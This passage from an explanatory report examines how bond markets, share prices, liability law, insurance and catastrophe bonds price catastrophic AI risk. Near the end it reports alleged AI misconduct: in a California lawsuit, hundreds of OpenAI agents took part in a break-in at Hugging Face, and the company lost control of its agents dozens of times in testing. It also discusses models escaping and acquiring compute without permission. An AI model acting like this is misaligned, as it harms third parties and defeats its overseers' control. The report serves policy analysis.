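| Releases | False dates, 15 days either side | False dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
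|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is therefore fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weaker over the full six weeks. A third test compared the size of each change in yields with the size of the change in the forecast. It also found a clear link over 15 days but not over 30.

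Two models were released on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. But leaving out any one release date made little difference. Leaving out certain sets of two or three made the results statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. The pattern also held when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

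Yields usually began to fall two or three weeks before a release, which is puzzling. The news may have leaked, since companies let some outside experts try new models early. But METR, for example, got GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release, and bond traders would have needed to hear about many of the models much earlier than that.

### What falling yields might mean

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Ramsey rule to estimate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the declines. They find that the average release lowered inflation-protected yields for periods starting ten years ahead by 0.098 points. Investors might have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (δ) by 0.098 points. Or, if γ is 2, they might have lowered their forecast of annual growth (g) by half as much, 0.049 points. A combination of the two would also fit.

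Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or 1.47 points in yearly growth. Both totals are hard to believe. Unless other news kept pushing the yearly chance back up, it must have started at 2.93% or higher. A 2.93% yearly chance would mean a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years. Real yields were only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the other terms in the rule would have had to add up to less than zero. Andrews and Farboodi call some of the model's assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations.

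The extreme outcome in Andrews and Farboodi's model could be very good or very bad. The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), called the two possibilities "doom" and "bliss". A bond's payment would be worthless in both cases, because either nobody would be left to spend it or nobody would need it. A 10% chance of doom therefore lowers the bond's price today by as much as a 10% chance of bliss. A fall in yields might mean that investors have become less afraid of doom or less hopeful about bliss.

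Andrews and Farboodi could at least check whether a change in the probability of doom or bliss was the whole explanation. Such a change wouldn't affect the ratio between the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond due on the same day. But the ratio did change around releases for bonds of about nine years or longer, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

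Yields may also have fallen because of greater uncertainty. People who don't know whether AI will take their jobs or make them rich may save more as a precaution. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty about AI's effect on growth would lower yields more for bonds that pay later, but they found no sign of this pattern. However, their model assumes that growth follows a bell curve, so it doesn't properly test the fear of a rare disaster. News of faster AI progress could also have lowered yields by making investors more worried about a disaster that leaves survivors.

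Unequal gains from AI would also fit the results. In Maresca's later model, good news about AI makes shareholders richer, while people who hold safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed a related explanation, in which AI makes wealthy households richer and they save much of the gain. Under either explanation, yields could fall while investors expected faster economic growth.

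AI might also make it easier for the US government to pay its debts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron say official budget estimates imply that if productivity growth slowed, spending would fall by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Faster growth would raise revenue far more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. This depends on Congress saving the extra revenue, and they note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up an earlier surplus.

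If this explanation were right, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year insurance, even though five-year bond yields fell. That counts against the explanation, but the insurance only covers default within five years, and many of the benefits to the budget would come later.

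None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. One reason may be that the releases weren't very disappointing. Metaculus forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, and that estimate rose slightly on average even around the "bad news" releases. Investors may have taken almost every release as evidence that AI would become very capable, and changed their minds only about when.

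Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, because AI news seems to move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. They can't tell which explanation for these price movements is right, but yields should have risen if investors were mainly learning that extinction was closer.

### Models that anyone can download

The four developers in the study release most of their best models without publishing the weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently. Other companies, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models that anyone can download and change. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares the two kinds using 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open.

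Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones. The overall change across all 47 releases was close to zero. If Björkegren is right, the large totals implied by the closed releases may come from counting only one kind of AI news.

The evidence that yields moved differently around open and closed releases was stronger than the evidence that they rose around open ones. In some tests, that rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. Open models tend to be less advanced, and many are Chinese, but neither fact explained the difference. When Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell after good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

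Investors might think open models spread the gains from AI more widely, which would weaken the effect of inequality on yields. Companies may also borrow more to build their own systems when they can download a model. Or investors may consider open models more dangerous, because nobody can withdraw them after release. This last explanation would fit the Ramsey rule, but so would a belief that open models are better for growth. The release dates might also coincide with other news that affects bonds.

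### Anthropic's first day of trading

Share prices are even harder to interpret. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at about $97, 17% above the offer price of $83. Its prospectus had warned that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. It is hard to tell from the rise whether investors had read the warning and decided that extinction was very unlikely.

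But the warning had been public since October, so the banks and their clients knew about it when they agreed on $83. The first-day rise shows that buyers wanted more shares at that price than were for sale. This often happens with new listings, because banks tend to choose a price at which they are confident of selling every share. The warning also included no probability. A company has a legal reason to disclose a serious danger whether it thinks the chance is 20% or one in 10,000.

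A share's closing price doesn't reveal how likely investors think extinction is, because it also depends on the profits they expect. Ignoring interest, a buyer who saw no risk of extinction would pay $97 for a share they expected to bring in $97. A buyer who put the risk at 20% would pay the same for a share they expected to bring in about $121 if humanity survived.

Comparing Anthropic's price with those of other companies reveals only a little about how much investors fear extinction, because extinction would end the other companies' profits too. That fear should lower the price of a young AI company more than that of an established supermarket chain, because the AI company's profits are further in the future. But measuring the effect would require knowing what investors would pay for Anthropic without that fear.

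Even a safe AI boom could raise or lower share prices. If the real yield is 3%, a share that will pay $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 today. If a boom doubled the payment but raised the yield to 7%, the share would be worth about $52. Chow and colleagues prefer bond yields for this reason. Some people may also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI, like the households in Chen's model, who use the shares as insurance against losing income.

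Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around the same 30 releases than around random dates. But investors do sometimes seem to react to a story about AI. In February 2026 American shares fell after the research firm Citrini published an essay imagining that AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Markets would stay open in a slump like that, so an investor who believed the essay could sell early and buy the shares back more cheaply afterwards.

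## Can liability and insurance put a price on the risk?

Investors would have a stronger reason to think about catastrophic risk if developers had to pay for the harm they cause. Courts and insurers already make companies pay for many other dangers. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion company with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 trillion of harm bore only $10 billion of the $500 billion expected yearly cost. Liability, insurance and catastrophe bonds could each make the company bear more of that cost, but none of them could cover anywhere near $50 trillion.

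### Negligence and strict liability

A company that took proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Product liability often falls between the two, because victims usually have to show that the product was defective.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a new model. It has taken every precaution a court would expect, but there is still a 1% chance that the model will do $50 billion of harm, an expected cost of $500 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing after an accident, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $200 million by releasing the model, so it would wait. Strict liability can therefore slow down a careful developer that is moving too fast, which negligence can't do.

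It can also keep useful models off the market. If customers would gain $400 million from the model beyond what they paid for it, releasing it would do more good than harm on average. The developer would still wait, because it doesn't receive that benefit.

Under either rule, victims have to connect their losses to a particular developer. This can be hard if, for example, a hacker used three companies' models and a stolen password. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm, partly because both the developer and the user shape what the agent does.

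The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law under which developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models. Victims could collect the whole amount from any developer in the chain, and the developers would then divide the damages according to how much each contributed. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A second draft takes the more familiar approach of treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

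No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Most of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its listing came from profits investors expected in the future, and much of it would disappear if the company caused a disaster. Its cash, about $249 billion after the listing, would be easier to collect. But if Anthropic went bankrupt, cloud companies and chip suppliers could claim some of it too.

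### Damages for near misses

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to charge developers for catastrophes too large to compensate. When a developer caused a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. To cover the full expected cost, the charge for each near miss would have to be:

chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe ÷ chance of a near miss

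If a developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm, the expected cost is $5 billion a year. If it also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, a charge of $50 billion per near miss would cover that expected cost, and a $1 trillion company could pay it. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the charge rises to $5 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. The company could afford the charge only if the chance of a near miss were at least 50% a year, which would reduce the charge to $1 trillion or less.

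Gan's model of the race gives some idea of what such charges could achieve. Suppose a developer expects to pay k dollars in near-miss damages for each dollar it expects to lose from the danger its own work creates. The hurdle for a month's delay is then 8.25% divided by 1 + k. The table combines this new calculation with the probabilities Gan reports for the same hurdles.

| Damages for each dollar of the developer's own expected loss (k) | Hurdle for a month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
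|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| $2 | 2.75% | 33% |
| $10 | 0.75% | 12% |
| $32 | 0.25% | 6% |

With three developers, damages of $2 would make each count its rivals' losses as well as its own, and damages of $32 would work as well as a common rule. The calculation assumes near misses become more common as the danger grows, and that developers have to pay before the takeoff period ends. That period lasts 18 months in Gan's baseline, and a large lawsuit can easily take longer.

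American courts probably couldn't impose charges this large. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the limit would be around $90 million, far below the $50 billion charge. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide their near misses.

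### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better, according to Eastland, though legal experts doubt that these laws are strong enough. The Institute for Law & AI told Congress that existing law would work well for some AI harms, but that courts can only decide the cases in front of them and may respond slowly.

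The clearest liability cases so far involve chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

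Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which had become law by early December:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law |
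| AI LEAD Act | Allow product liability claims against developers, and sometimes against companies that deploy their models |
| RISE Act | Protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the liability clause in the SAFE AI Act "ambitious". The clause would cover people who had never bought anything from the developer, whom customers' demand for safety protects least. The draft also includes civil penalties for breaking its safety rules, which its sponsors emphasised when they published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A regulator could impose a penalty before anyone is hurt.

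Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy both deal with harm caused by AI agents. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported on the CLAIM Act in October, and Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) describes the senators' bill. Hawley is a Republican, and his call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

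Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, a company that deployed a model could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. Victims might therefore still be able to sue the deployer if a disaster bankrupted the developer. Two other Senate drafts would give AI companies a legal duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes one from March, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes one from September that would also override state AI laws.

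The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits (VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot", because a company that can't be sued has less reason to hide how it works. But the company also has less reason to prevent harm.

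The European Union has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, though some members of the European Parliament want to try again (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). A separate EU directive takes effect on 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries and some other losses that defects cause.

### California's case against OpenAI

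On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

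Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and calls it a "public nuisance" (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). In law, a public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. The state still has to prove these allegations.

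California is seeking $2,500 per violation and says about 700 agents took part in the July attack, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If the court counted one violation per agent, the penalty would be $1.75 million, or about 70 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If it instead counted one violation for each person OpenAI had misled, the penalty for misleading a million people would be $2.5 billion.

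Bonta also wants a court order to end the danger, which could matter more than the money. If OpenAI had to contain its agents better before running further tests, it would lose time in the race. Its rivals wouldn't have to follow the order, though they might improve their own testing to avoid a similar lawsuit.

### How insurers could make developers safer

Insurance can make a company more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer can check the company's precautions. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover against an accident that has a 2% chance of happening each year. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would set the premium at $10 million a year. If the developer halved the risk and the insurer could check this, the premium would fall to $5 million. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would stay the same, and the developer would have less reason to be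 careful because the insurer would cover the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout studies when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect the companies they cover, refuse to cover careless ones, leave them to bear part of each loss and fund safety research. They have the most room to reduce risk when a company's customers and the courts put little pressure on it to be careful. Trout thinks this pressure is most likely to be weak for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers.

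Frontier AI meets this first condition. Developers are racing for market share, much of the benefit of their safety research goes to rivals, and Trout thinks many founders are overconfident. A premium could help with overconfidence, since a founder who thinks an accident is nearly impossible would still have to pay for cover every year.

It is less clear that insurers would do the job well. AI is new and changes quickly, so they have little data. Insurers competing for customers sometimes charge too little, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing the danger. Trout concludes that the market probably won't solve this by itself, and proposes that governments require developers to buy cover with these features:

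- It would apply only to catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude.
- A single specialist insurer would ideally provide it, so that no competitor could win customers by charging too little or inspecting less.
- That insurer would preferably be a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, and would want the mutual to be strict with its rivals.
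- Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover only itself.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could benefit from such a rule, though it didn't fund the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, are more doubtful that liability and insurance can make AI safe.

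An insurer would at least have more information than it did a year ago. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The insurer could make cover depend on the auditors' findings if developers agreed to share them.

### Who covers AI losses now?

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure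 that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Other companies sell AI insurance, mostly to businesses that use AI. Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses from models that perform worse than expected. AIUC has offered cover of up to $50 million for mistakes by AI agents.

Frontier developers have found it harder to get enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay that year to settle a copyright lawsuit from authors. Insurers may have changed their terms since 2025, but the limits would have to be far higher to cover a catastrophe.

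### What nuclear power did

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. American insurers would provide only $60 million of cover per reactor, and companies didn't want to build plants with so little. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage, more than 12 times the cap.

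Congress later replaced most of the government's cover with a shared pool. The system now has three layers:

| Layer | Who pays? | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers of the plant | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor | about $15.8 billion |
| Third | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The owners pay into the second layer only if an accident costs more than the first layer covers, and they can spread their payments over several years. After a serious release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no American accident has yet required payments from the second.

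Japan made nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, with no cap, but after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 the plant's owner, Tepco, couldn't pay everyone it owed. The government provided the money for compensation, which has since passed 10 trillion yen, and took control of the company in 2012.

AI developers could afford a similar pool. If five of them shared the $16.3 billion in the first two layers, each would have to promise about $3.3 billion. Anthropic received almost 28 times that much from its stock market listing. The pool would also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, although a careless developer would pay no more into the second layer than a careful one.

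Copying the cap could make developers less careful. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the $1 trillion company's expected loss would fall from $10 billion a year to no more than $163 million. The cap made sense for Congress in 1957 because it wanted more companies to build reactors, but AI developers are already building as fast as they can. Nuclear plants also need a government licence and regular inspections, so their safety record doesn't show that insurance alone would be enough.

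### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sometimes pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A $100 million bond might work like this:

1. Investors pay $100 million to a separate company, which keeps the money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a fee, called a coupon, of perhaps $12 million a year.
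3. If nothing happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.
4. If a defined AI disaster happens, some or all of the $100 million goes towards compensation and the investors lose it.

The coupon depends on how much investors expect to lose. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times as much to compensate investors for uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. No data support the 2% estimate. Five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and the proposal suggests that the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

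The calculation also works in reverse, so the coupon could be used to estimate the risk. Investors in past catastrophe bonds have usually wanted a coupon that covers the expected loss plus two to five times that amount. A 12% coupon would therefore suggest an expected loss of between 2% and 4% a year. This would be a clearer measure of the risk than a share price, which also depends on profits. But investors might want a higher coupon if the bond would lose money at the same time as their shares, as it probably would in an AI disaster. If nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be very high, or investors might not trust the terms.

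The proposal would use an independent safety index to charge careful developers less. The saving would be small at first. On a $100 million bond, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that every two hours on computing for future models. A developer wouldn't delay a model to save that much, although it might make some cheap safety improvements.

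### Who would decide that a catastrophe had happened?

A catastrophe bond needs a trigger, the event that makes investors pay. One option is a court ruling, which would be accurate but could take years. Another is a measurable threshold, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of computing power without permission. This would be much faster, but it might miss a real disaster or react to a harmless event. A third option is the industry's total losses from AI, which would avoid arguments about which company was responsible but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that crossing the threshold sets money aside and a court later decides whether to release it.

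The $320 million of pandemic bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017 show how hard it is to choose a good trigger. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in other countries. They paid out for Covid-19 only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. Losses from AI are also harder to count than deaths from a virus, because people might argue for years about whether a model was responsible.

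Pricing the risk also requires estimating the odds. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI presents a deeper problem than a lack of data, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. By contrast, researchers may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is.

Under one proposal, a group would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The two groups would repeat this regularly so that they overlook fewer possible disasters. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The US Treasury has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

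In the simplest version of the calculation, the expected loss per year is the number of disasters expected each year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose underwriters know of one kind of disaster, which should happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. They then think of another kind, which has a one-in-1,000 chance each year and would cost $10 trillion. Adding this one scenario raises the expected loss by $10 billion to $12 billion a year, six times the original estimate.

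Detailed stories can also make people less afraid. It may seem likely that AI will bring down the power grid until someone has to describe each step and the defences that would have to fail. Under Carpenter and colleagues' model, the writers and underwriters would ideally be independent, which might stop people from believing too strongly in their own stories. The underwriters' figures would still be judgements, and it could take decades to find out whether they were any good. An insurer could use them to set a price, but the price would be no more reliable than the figures.

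### The largest disasters

Even together, these sources of money would cover only a small part of the $50 trillion disaster:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance in 2025 | up to $300 million | 0.0006% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as proposed | up to $500 million | 0.001% |
| A pool as large as the nuclear one | $16.3 billion | 0.03% |
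| Anthropic's cash after its listing | about $249 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's whole value at its listing | about $1.5 trillion | 3% |

Governments could pay for more of the damage, as Japan's did, but developers who expected a bailout would have less reason to prevent the damage.

Extinction would leave no victims to compensate, no court to order payment, and nobody to collect on a policy or a bond. Insurers and investors would therefore have no reason to charge extra for that risk.

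Charging developers for smaller disasters might still make extinction less likely. AI Frontiers expects its bonds to have this effect but offers no evidence. The effect seems plausible where the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster. If OpenAI had to pay enough for the break-in at Hugging Face, it would contain and monitor its agents better, which should also make it harder for a more capable model to escape. If faster work led to more of the smaller disasters, liability for them could also make every developer slow down.

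As with customers' demand for safety, the effect would be weaker for dangers that give no warning, because a developer with a perfect claims record would pay a low premium. Developers might also move safety staff from problems that don't cost them money to problems that do. Weil's near-miss damages address part of this by raising the damages for a small failure that could have been much worse, but a court can award them only if somebody notices the near miss.
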